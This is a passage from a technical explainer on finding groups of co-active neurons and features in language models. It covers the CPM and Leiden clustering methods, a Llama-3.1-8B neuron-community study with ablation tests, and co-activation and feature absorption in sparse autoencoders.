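Merging two groups adds the weights of all links between them to the score and subtracts γ for every new pair, so it raises the score only if the average weight between the groups exceeds γ. For example, a group of six and a group of four have 24 pairs between them. If the only link has a weight of 1,000, the average is about 42, so the groups would merge at γ = 32 but stay separate at γ = 64 and above. The accidental links described earlier, with *z*-scores of about 8.5, are too weak to group even two neurons at any of these values of γ.

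This rule doesn't depend on the size of the graph. In a ring of five-node groups where every link has a weight of 1, neighbouring groups merge if γ is below 1/25, no matter how many groups the ring contains. Traag and colleagues use this idea to formally define when a method is free of the resolution limit. If we keep some of the groups from the best division of a graph and delete everything else, those groups must still be the best division of what is left. CPM meets this condition, unlike modularity.

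With CPM, γ still sets how strongly connected a group must be. CPM can split a large group whose members have few direct links, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. For example, a group of 42 neurons has 861 pairs. If only a fifth of them passed the threshold, with an average weight of 300, the average over all pairs would be 60. That is below a γ of 64, so CPM would split the group.

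### Louvain and Leiden

A graph can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so programs improve a division step by step. The Louvain algorithm, which works with either modularity or CPM, starts with every node in its own group. It moves nodes one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises the score most. When no move helps, it turns each group into a single node, adds up the links between groups, and repeats the process on this smaller graph.

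Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe a flaw in this procedure. The algorithm can move a node that is the only link between two halves of a group. The halves are then disconnected within the group, but they may stay together because moving any one of the remaining nodes to another group would lower modularity. Once the algorithm has merged the group into a single node, it can't separate the halves. In tests on six real networks, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised modularity. The networks included Amazon products and links between web pages, so the percentages for neurons could differ.

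The Leiden algorithm adds a step that can break such groups apart:

1. Local moves: put all nodes in a queue in random order. Take each node in turn and move it to another group if this raises the score. After a move, put the node's neighbours outside its new group back in the queue if they aren't already in it.
2. Refinement: inside each group, start again from single nodes and merge them into well-connected parts. Choose at random among the mergers that raise the score, with larger gains more likely. A group may end up as one part or several.
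3. Aggregation: turn each part into a single node, but let the parts of one group start the next round together. Return to step 1, where parts can now move to other groups as a whole.

Every group is connected after each complete run of these steps. If we keep using the result as the starting point for another run, the algorithm eventually reaches a division in which moving any subset of a group elsewhere would not raise the score, though this may not be the best possible division. A single run is not enough to get the full benefit. Leiden leaves more groups badly connected than Louvain does after the first run, but fewer from the second run onwards.

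Both algorithms are fast on sparse graphs because they never have to look at pairs without a link. With CPM, moving a single neuron into a group of *n* others adds

(total weight of its links to the group) − γ × *n*

To calculate what a neuron adds by joining a group, the program needs only the neuron's links and the size of the group. If a neuron has links of 400, 350 and 500 to three members of a four-neuron group, joining at γ = 256 adds 1,250 − 4 × 256 = 226. The missing fourth link counts as zero and takes up no memory. Ten million links need about 160 MB if we list each one under both of its neurons, while a table of all 105 billion pairs of Llama's neurons needs 421 GB at 4 bytes per pair.

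The largest network that Traag and colleagues tested has 39 million nodes and about 780 million links, much larger than a co-activation graph for Llama is likely to be after thresholding. On a citation network with 9.8 million nodes and about 100 million links, Leiden's first run took about two minutes and later runs about 40 seconds each. Leiden's first run was 1.6 to 20 times faster than Louvain's, mainly because Leiden revisits only nodes whose surroundings have changed. The gap was widest when the groups were hard to tell apart. On an artificial graph with ten million nodes, one run took almost 2.5 days with Louvain and less than ten minutes with Leiden.

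Other methods besides Leiden also work at this scale. Ronhovde and Nussinov (2008), in *Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection*, ran a method closely related to Leiden on artificial graphs with up to 40 million nodes and more than a billion links. For any of these methods, producing the links is the slow part. Leiden makes random choices that can lead to different groups each time, so one run is not enough to show that a group is stable.

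### Merging by description length

We can also group two units if treating them as one would shorten a description of what the model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pieces of a model's weights. It splits each weight matrix of a small language model (67 million parameters) into "subcomponents", each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs on each token. One mechanism may use subcomponents from several matrices, so the paper groups those that the model needs on the same tokens.

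They look for the grouping with the lowest cost

Σ *s*ᵢ × (log₂ *k* + α × *r*ᵢ)

where *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is the number of tokens on which the model needs group *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The model counts as needing a group whenever it needs at least one member. The first term, log₂ *k*, is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of *k*. The second represents the length of the group's own description, and α sets how much that matters.

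Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so naming one takes 13.3 bits. The model needs each of two subcomponents on 1,000 tokens, and needs both on 900 of those. If we keep them separate, we name a group 2,000 times. If we merge them, we name one group 1,100 times but describe both subcomponents each time, for a total of 2,200 descriptions instead of 2,000. Merging saves 900 × 13.3 bits and adds 200 × α for the extra descriptions, so it lowers the total if α is below about 60. If the two overlapped on only 100 tokens, α would have to be below 0.74.

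For two equally frequent subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues give the general rule that merging helps if

α < *p*/(1 − *p*) × (log₂ *k*)/2

where *p* is the probability that the model needs one subcomponent when it needs the other. With α at 1 and 10,000 groups, they merge if *p* is above 13%. Anyone who implements the method should note that the published formula for the change in cost uses the symbol for joint activity, but the rule above follows only if that symbol stands for the number of tokens on which the model needs either group.

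The algorithm starts with each subcomponent on its own and ranks all possible mergers by how much they change the cost, lowest first. It picks one at random, favoring those ranked higher, because always taking the top merger can lead to a poor grouping later. The top merger has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 63% chance. The algorithm keeps merging until only one group is left, then returns to the groups it had when further mergers began to raise the cost. We don't have to choose the number of groups, although α largely determines it.

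Unlike a *z*-score, this cost doesn't subtract the overlap expected by chance. If two subcomponents are each needed on 90% of tokens, independently of each other, *p* is 0.9 and they merge for any α below about 60. The method also has to rank every pair of groups before each merger. This model uses about 10,000 subcomponents, which gives 50 million pairs at the start, and Llama's neurons would give 105 billion.

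Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, and that the method misses mechanisms whose parts work at different token positions. They rarely used the groups in their analysis, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. One exception is their study of how the model predicts a closing angle bracket, where they identify a "left angled brackets" component with subcomponents in the attention blocks of two layers. There is therefore little evidence so far for or against the clustering.

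### Groups made for speed

Some researchers group neurons to make a model run faster rather than to explain it. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) divided the neurons of each MLP block into "experts" of equal size. One version builds a co-activation graph and splits it into equal parts, minimizing the total weight of the links between them. Another groups neurons with similar input weights. A small "router" then picks which experts to run for each input. Zhang and colleagues reported keeping over 95% of the original performance while using 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters, and a twofold speedup when using 25%.

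Giving every expert the same number of neurons makes the computation efficient, but this has no basis in how the model works. If each expert has 32 neurons, a real group of six shares its expert with 26 other neurons, and a group of 42 is split between experts. The speedup shows that neurons which fire together are often in the same expert, but it doesn't show that each expert has its own function.

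The smartphone system described earlier arranges neurons in a single order instead of in groups, because phones can read one long stretch of storage much faster than many scattered pieces. Each neuron has at most two neighbours in this order, so only 14,335 of the 103 million pairs in a layer of Llama can be adjacent, and most of the information in a co-activation graph is lost. Its developers measured an average speedup of 1.49 times over the best earlier method across several phones and models. This figure includes gains from better reading and caching while the model runs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

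### Overlapping groups and several resolutions

All the graph methods above put each unit in exactly one group. This works for storage, where duplicates take up space, and for a rough map of a network, but it is a poor fit for neurons with several roles, such as those that help represent all seven days of the week.

Imagine two groups of five neurons with no links between them, and an eleventh neuron that belongs to both. Within each group, and between the eleventh neuron and all ten others, every link has a weight of 300. CPM divides them as follows:

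| γ | Best division |
|---|---|
| 32 | One group of eleven |
| 64, 128 or 256 | One group of six and one of five |
| 512 or 1,024 | Eleven separate neurons |

No value of the resolution γ gives the correct answer, which is two groups of six that share a neuron. At middle values, the method assigns the shared neuron to one of the groups arbitrarily. Changing γ only makes the groups larger or smaller.

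A simple fix is to add each neuron, after clustering, to every group with which its average link weight exceeds γ. The eleventh neuron's average weight with the group it was left out of is 300, so at γ = 256 it would join that group too. This works only if each group would still form without the shared neuron. If two mechanisms share most of their neurons, a single clustering will probably merge them, and a factorisation that gives each neuron a weight in every factor is a better starting point.

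Groups also vary in size and in how strongly their members are linked, a separate problem that using several resolutions solves. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied an earlier method with an adjustable resolution. They found no principle for choosing the right resolution in advance and doubted that any single score for the whole graph can find all communities when their sizes vary widely. CPM removes the dependence on the size of the graph, but a pair of neurons with a *z*-score of 900 and a loose group with an average of 50 still need different values of γ. Shilov and colleagues therefore pool the groups from all six values, which recovers some that any single value would miss.

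Pooled groups can overlap, mostly because a small group at a high γ lies inside a larger one at a low γ. The same group can also appear at several values of γ. For example, if our six neurons have an average weight of 300 among themselves and 40 with their closest neighbours, they can form the same group at γ = 64, 128 and 256. We should count these copies as one group when reporting the number of groups. The range of γ over which a group persists is also useful, because a group that keeps the same members while γ quadruples depends less on the choice of γ than one that appears at a single value.

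## Neuron communities from ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B

In a November 2026 preprint from Goodfire and Imperial College, Shilov and colleagues combined several of these methods to search almost all of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons. They first found neurons that repeatedly matter for the same predictions, and only then worked out what each group does. Arora and colleagues had instead started from a chosen behaviour, subject–verb agreement, and looked for the neurons behind it. Shilov and colleagues call their groups communities, and tested them by switching neurons off on prompts that the search had not used.

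### From prompts to candidate groups

The search has five steps:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts and give every neuron an attribution score (activation times gradient) at the last token.
2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29. This leaves out the last two layers and gives a list of 150 neurons per prompt.
3. Count how often each pair appears on the same list. Link two neurons if they appear together at least five times and have a *z*-score of at least 8.
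4. Divide the graph into groups with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions (γ from 32 to 1,024), and pool the results.
5. Take the 17 always-on neurons out of the groups, and keep the groups with at most 128 neurons.

The limit of 128 neurons is arbitrary, as the researchers say, but strict, because 128 is 0.03% of the 430,080 neurons in the 30 layers.

A link in this graph means that two neurons often affect the same predictions. An inactive neuron has a score of zero, so linked neurons also tend to be active on the same prompts. But neurons that fire together aren't always linked, because many of them have little effect on the next token and never appear in the lists.

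To check that the score picks out the right neurons, the team used a known mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. To find these neurons, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between prompts and located the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors align best with those directions. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowers accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowers it only to 86%.

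Of the 28 neurons, 17 ranked among the layer's top 40 by attribution on addition prompts. Shilov and colleagues recovered a larger share of the known neurons on the other three kinds of question.

| Type of question | Known neurons | In the top 40 by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

Forty neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known ones, so the score works here. We shouldn't expect it to match the reference list perfectly, because a neuron's output vector can point in the right direction while the neuron has little effect on a typical prompt. The list may also be incomplete, since Feucht and colleagues suspect their cutoff excluded some neurons that help with large numbers.

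### Three tests for a group

Two neurons can appear on the same lists without forming a mechanism, so the groups that come out of the search are only candidates. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8.9 million new prompts. For a given prompt, group and set of layers, they reran the model with some of the MLP neurons in those layers set to zero at the last token. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities had moved, using the KL divergence:

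*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) × log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The sum runs over all tokens *y*. *p*(*y*) is the probability that the intact model gives to a token, and *q*(*y*) is the probability after the intervention. If nothing changes, *D* is zero. If the intact model gives the next token a probability of 100%, then with natural logarithms, a *D* of 0.2 means that this probability drops to 82%, and a *D* of 0.7 means that it drops to 50%.

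| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | Only the members of the group | *D* of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | *D* of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | *D* of at least 0.7 |

A group explains a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers.

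Sufficiency alone would be too easy to satisfy, because many layers contribute little to a particular prediction. Switching off every neuron in such a layer would barely change the prediction, so any group would pass. Layer necessity rules this out. The interventions for sufficiency and layer necessity differ only in whether the group is active, so when the prediction fails without the group and recovers with it, the always-on neurons can't have caused the recovery.

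Community necessity shows that the intact model relies on the group, but requiring it makes the tests miss some real mechanisms. If other neurons can compensate for the loss of a group, removing the group has little effect and it fails the test.

"Explains" has a narrow meaning here because the attention blocks and the MLP blocks in all other layers run normally during the tests. A group that passes in a single layer can replace that layer's neurons on that prompt, but the rest of the model still does most of the computation that produces the prediction.

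### How many predictions the groups explain

The groups explain at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts (about 910,000). The share falls if we require one group to explain several layers at once or allow only very small groups.

| Largest group allowed | Layers the group must explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
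| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

About 84% of the explained prompts have a group that works in four or more layers together, so most don't depend on a lucky result in one layer. In the last row, on one prompt in 40, 16 or fewer neurons, together with any always-on neurons, are enough to replace more than 114,000 neurons in eight layers.

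At γ = 256, the ten most useful groups explain about 1.5% of all prompts, roughly a quarter of the 5.74% explained by all the groups at that resolution.

No single resolution had higher coverage than γ = 256. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values of γ between 0.25 and 2,048 and calculated the coverage of all 16,384 combinations. The table gives the best combination of each size up to six.

| Values of γ | Prompts explained |
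|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All 14 values | 10.37% |

The best pair of resolutions is 128 and 512 rather than a pair that includes 256, probably because 128 and 512 are further apart and so each finds more groups that the other misses. Pooling all six resolutions nearly doubles the coverage of the best single one, which is strong evidence that groups in this model differ in size or in how tightly they are linked. Resolutions below 32 add almost nothing, possibly because groups at such loose settings grow past the 128-neuron limit.

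Choosing the resolutions on the same prompts used to measure coverage could inflate the result. The researchers therefore repeated the choice using only the search prompts, and the same six values came out best. Coverage was also nearly the same on old prompts (10.21%) and new ones (10.28%), so the groups are not just a product of chance patterns in the original ten million.

### Six neurons for "an"

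Removing only the six neurons for "an" gives a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of the next token, this would cut that token's probability to less than 1%. Removing about 86,000 other neurons in the same six layers, and keeping only the group and the always-on neurons, gives a median of 0.053, which would leave the token's probability at 95%.

The experiment that revealed redundant voting also shows how the six neurons' roles differ. Shilov and colleagues switched off the rest of these layers, except for the always-on neurons, and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each of the six. They used 100 prompts on which the group passes the tests. The table gives the most informative results.

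| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the group's strongest member. On its own, it predicts about as well as the four neurons that remain when we remove those in layers 5 and 14. But removing only the layer 14 neuron leaves the group's prediction almost unchanged, and the pair in layers 5 and 12 achieves most of the full group's performance without it. That pair also predicts better than the four remaining neurons, so which neurons are kept matters more than how many.

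Because of this redundancy, a search that removes one neuron at a time would make each of the six look unimportant, even though the prediction collapses when all six are removed. Searching for neurons that repeatedly score highly on the same prompts avoids this problem, because redundant neurons can all score highly together.

These results fit the idea that each neuron separately promotes the same output, but they don't prove it. A neuron in layer 5 could promote the right words directly, or partly by activating the neurons in layers 12 and 14. To tell which, one would have to remove the layer 5 neuron while holding the later neurons' activations fixed.

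A second group, which works very differently, has seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27 and supports copying a name or term that appeared earlier in the prompt. Removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. At that divergence, a token that the intact model was certain of would have a probability of less than 0.1%. The neuron is in the group's earliest layer, so some of the other six may depend on it, but its importance doesn't show that it could do the copying without them.

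The graph barely shows this difference, because members of both groups often appear together on the lists, and pair scores can't show whether the members back each other up or all depend on one neuron. The researchers ran the same experiment on two more groups of nine neurons, one for the plural "-s" and one for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and found that redundancy varies from group to group. Four groups out of thousands are too few to say which arrangement is typical.

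### What the groups do

To get an overview, Shilov and colleagues selected the 5,281 groups at γ = 256 that each explain at least ten new prompts. For each group, they gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 of these prompts, along with Llama's top predictions before and after the group's removal. The language model assigned each group one of 23 labels, which the researchers had written by hand and sorted into eight classes.

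| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The largest class of groups completes common phrases such as "make up". Only about 150 groups handle grammar, but they explain a large share of the prompts because the same few rules apply in many sentences. There are three times as many topic groups, which promote the vocabulary of subjects such as football or abstract algebra, but they explain far fewer prompts.

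Token suppression groups mostly make the model less likely to predict one ordinary word, such as "fraction" or "salt". Removing such a group makes the model predict that word in many unrelated contexts, even where it makes no sense. The search can find these groups because the attribution score ignores signs.

The classes also differ in depth. Neurons for completing split words are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Grammar neurons are concentrated from layer 18 onwards, and token suppression neurons in the last layers. Retrieval and computation neurons peak between layers 17 and 22, which fits with the addition neurons being in layer 18.

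The percentages are rough. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad, and they present the classes only as an illustration of what the groups might do. They also told the language model how often to expect two of the labels, based on an earlier manual review of 1,378 groups, and to apply those labels more strictly if they came up too often. The frequencies of these two labels are therefore not independent measurements.

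Many of the behaviours are frequent and require an exact answer, such as closing a bracket or continuing a list. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training dedicates small groups of neurons to such behaviours because this reduces interference from other functions, but they did not test this. Frequent behaviours also provide more joint counts, so the search would find them more easily even if rare behaviours used equally small groups.

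### Attribution and plain co-activation

Scoring neurons by attribution takes a backward pass as well as a forward pass. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in a separate experiment with one million prompts, which helps show what the extra computation achieves. Each score selected five neurons per layer, and the rest of the pipeline and the three tests stayed the same. The table shows the share of about 852,000 test prompts that each version explained with its 10,000 most useful groups.

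| Score used to select the neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually follows | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
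| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The gradient makes the biggest difference, although adding the activation raises coverage by more than 50%. The choice of target for the gradient matters much less. The top prediction has an advantage as a target because the tests measure changes in the model's own predictions rather than in its accuracy on the text.

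To make the shuffled groups, which serve as a baseline, the researchers took the best method's groups that each explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them, always within the same layer. For example, if one group has neuron P in layer 5 and Q in layer 12, and another has R in layer 5 and S in layer 12, shuffling might put P with S and R with Q. This changes which neurons are grouped together, but each group keeps its size and its layers, and each neuron appears in groups as often as before.

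These groups still explain 2.91% of prompts. They consist of influential neurons, and with thousands of groups, some will suit a given prompt by chance. A neuron as influential as the critical one in the copying group might also pass the tests when grouped with the wrong neurons. The remaining seven percentage points depend on having the right neurons together, which is the best evidence that the search finds real groups and not just important neurons.

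More surprisingly, all three scores based on activation alone explain slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups. Grouping neurons that fire strongly together, the most obvious approach, did no better on these tests than grouping influential neurons at random. Standardising the activations made no improvement, so differences in scale don't explain this. Allowing for the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream didn't help either. The important factor seems to be whether that vector points in a direction that affects the current prediction, and only the gradient contains this information.

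The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain co-activation. The shuffled groups reuse neurons from groups that had already passed the tests, while the activation-based groups had no such preselection. The tests also measure only effects on the next token, which is exactly what the gradient estimates, so a group that reliably detects Texas would fail them wherever the next word doesn't depend on the state. Each version recorded only five neurons per layer, so the experiment doesn't cover correlations computed from all activations. The result is a reason not to assume that neurons which fire together also act together on the output, but it doesn't show that their joint firing is meaningless.

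The experiment also suggests that ten million prompts may be more than the method needs. Groups found using one million prompts explained 9.94% of test prompts, compared with 10.28% in the main search. The two figures come from different test prompts and different numbers of groups, so the true gain from the extra data could be larger or smaller.

### Limits of the search

The model's predictions on nearly 90% of the test prompts remain unexplained. Some of these may depend on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. Others may depend on small groups that the search missed because too few prompts activated them, because the score ranked their neurons too low, or because the Leiden algorithm split them up. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit on what small groups can explain. The groups are also sensitive to the data, so a mixture with more code or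 conversation would probably give a different figure.

The search is also limited because it covers only the last token and, at each resolution, puts each neuron in only one group. Two mechanisms of similar size that share a neuron therefore compete for it, even when we pool the resolutions.

As with the residual-stream hubs, setting a neuron to zero can disturb the model just because zero is far from the neuron's usual value. This could make more groups look necessary than really are. The token suppression result seems especially vulnerable to this problem, since the model might default to "salt" only because zeroing removed a constant correction. Replacing the activations with their averages would show how many of these groups depend on the prompt.

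Tests of sufficiency also depend on this choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how well a known circuit preserves a model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Replacing the ablated components with their average activations gave higher scores than replacing them with activations from other prompts. The scores also changed with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

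All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the team that designed the search also chose the tests and the thresholds. Goodfire has publicly argued that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers believe. According to Hindustan Times, its researcher Nick Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning. This makes an outside check more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

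*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides a partial check. Li and Subramani studied neuron circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They then set to zero the neurons that were selected in at least half of a task's examples. Accuracy on the task fell by 27 to 29 percentage points more than when they zeroed another task's neurons. The result held when they used average activations instead of zeros. The neurons shared across a task's examples are therefore fairly specific to that task, as we would expect if the models had reusable groups.

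But the shared neurons made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. In models with 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, this is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, many more than the 128 that Shilov and colleagues allow in a group, so the low percentage doesn't contradict their findings. It suggests that most of the neurons with some influence on a prediction differ from one example to the next, even within a single task. This may be one reason small recurring groups explain so few prompts.

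Li and Subramani also compared two attribution methods and found that their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. In the Llama experiment, the four scores that combine activation and gradient explained similar shares of prompts, but they may have found different groups. A different attribution method might find another set of communities that passes the tests just as well.

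## Co-activation among sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

A model's learned features, unlike its neurons, depend on the sparse autoencoder or transcoder that researchers train after the model itself. Researchers choose the number of features in this dictionary, which can far exceed the number of neurons. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features form 450 trillion pairs, and a table of co-activation counts with 4 bytes per pair would take up 1.8 petabytes. But on average only 235 features are active at a token, so a program that counts only active pairs makes about 27,000 updates per token.

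The average feature in this dictionary fires on one token in 128,000. If all the features fired independently at that rate, ten million tokens would contain about 85 million pairs that fire together twice, but almost certainly none that fire together five times. Requiring a pair to fire together at least a few times therefore removes most coincidences between rare features, but it also removes real links that the sample is too small to show.

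The training objective also affects which features fire together, because it rewards dictionaries that need few active features. Two features may fire together, or never fire together, because of how the dictionary divides up the model's activations.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew.

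Feature absorption causes a general feature to fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for US cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever the text mentions a dog. An autoencoder with one latent per concept needs both latents active at 1, so a penalty on the sum of the activations comes to 2. If the dog latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours this solution because the penalty is lower, and the animal latent then fires only on other animals.

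Toy models, in which researchers build the data from known features, show the same effect. When the data has four features and one fires only when another does, an ordinary autoencoder with four latents learns exactly this arrangement.

Absorption can cause a co-activation search to miss a real link. If animals are present on 20% of tokens and dogs on 5%, the phi coefficient of the two concepts is 0.46. After absorption, the animal latent no longer fires on dog tokens. It fires on the other 15% of animal tokens and never together with the dog latent, so phi drops to −0.10.

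Training can also make the latents for unrelated concepts depend on each other. In another toy model, four features each fire independently on 20% of inputs, and the autoencoder has eight latents. It uses one of the spare latents for the combination of two features, and the latents for the separate features don't fire when both are present. Each of these two latents then fires on 16% of inputs, but never with the other, so their phi is −0.19.

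In these toy models, using the same weights to read and write each latent prevents both problems, but not when there are fewer latents than features, because latents then mix in parts of other concepts that often occur with their own. Autoencoders with shared weights trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of absorption. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders can show just as much absorption as autoencoders, even with an added linear path from the MLP block's input to its output.

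More generally, the concepts that occur together most often are the hardest for a dictionary to separate. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a threshold for this. To recover all of *n* features, its training algorithm needs their co-occurrence, on the paper's own measure, to stay below

1/√*n*

In a test with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, the threshold was 0.06, and the learned latents clearly matched the true features only below it. For 16,384 features, the formula gives a threshold of 0.008. Real text may not satisfy the theory's assumptions, so we shouldn't apply this number to a language model. But the theory suggests that a dictionary may be least reliable for the related concepts that a co-activation search is meant to find.

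### Clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested how independent the latents of real autoencoders are. They used seven autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 latents, and others for Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as active if its value was above 1.5. They linked latents by the Jaccard similarity of their firing and removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 members. For Gemma, they excluded the marker at the start of each text because many latents fired together on it.

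Only a small fraction of the latents formed clusters. Many pairs of latents fired together less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together more often. In larger autoencoders, the clusters were smaller and included a smaller share of the latents.

Part of this trend may come from the method. The limit of 200 sets a different threshold for each autoencoder, so links may have to be stronger in one autoencoder than in another to form a cluster. Wide autoencoders also need more text. In GPT-2, the number of active latents levels off at around 30 per token, which gives 435 active pairs. The largest autoencoder has 1.2 billion pairs, so an average pair fires together about once in 2.8 million tokens. Clarke and colleagues counted active latents on a sample of about 2 million tokens, so some links between rare latents could be missing only because the sample was too small.

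In one cluster from layer 12 of Gemma, one latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". When both are active, the text tends to contain phrases with meanings in between, from "many of" to "almost all of" as the first latent weakens and the second strengthens. The pair therefore carries information that neither latent carries alone. In a GPT-2 cluster, some latents identify the day of the week, while another indicates whether the token begins with a space.

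Other clusters reflect ambiguity. Latents for different meanings of "how" are active together when the text could fit more than one meaning, as when the use of "how" falls between its uses in "how are you" and "how tough this is". Clarke and colleagues suggest using this co-activation to measure a model's uncertainty about a word. They chose these examples by inspection, so we don't know what share of clusters can be interpreted this clearly.

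Features that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues computed phi between each feature in Gemma 2 2B and the features closest to it in direction, and found higher values than for random pairs. The difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two features with similar input weights respond to the same activation vectors. This is another reason for caution about choosing a co-occurrence measure by how well it agrees with the features' directions.

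### Modules from a handful of prompts

Clusters become more convincing if changing them changes the model's answers in a predictable way. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream. They gave the model short prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". For each prompt, they did the following:

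1. Select every feature that is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text.
4. Treat each connected group of the remaining features as a candidate module.

Even though the correlation threshold is high, it is easy to reach in a prompt of a few dozen tokens. For example, two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. The residual stream also carries information from one layer to the next, so two linked features may just detect the same information at different layers.

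The researchers then switched off each module and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect. From these, they chose the modules for each concept and relation by hand, combining several in two of the three tasks. The automatic feature descriptions were a poor guide. For example, none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

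For the main test, they asked the questions in a new format, switched off the module for one concept or relation, and amplified the module for another. For instance, when they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module in a question about languages, the model answered "English". The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified module.

| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
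|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China with Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital with language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The method works well for countries but much less well for verbs, whose relations included synonyms and the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms depend too much on context for a fixed group of features to produce them.

They also repeated the test on country facts with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. The success rates were 83%, 83% and 75%, so the groups added 10 to 15 percentage points. This supports using groups, but also shows that a single feature per concept or relation is often enough. A stricter comparison would use groups of the same size that combine the most influential feature with randomly chosen ones.

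Most of the modules were fairly specific to one task. Removing the country-fact modules left accuracy on the other two tasks at 93% and 100%, but removing the verb modules lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

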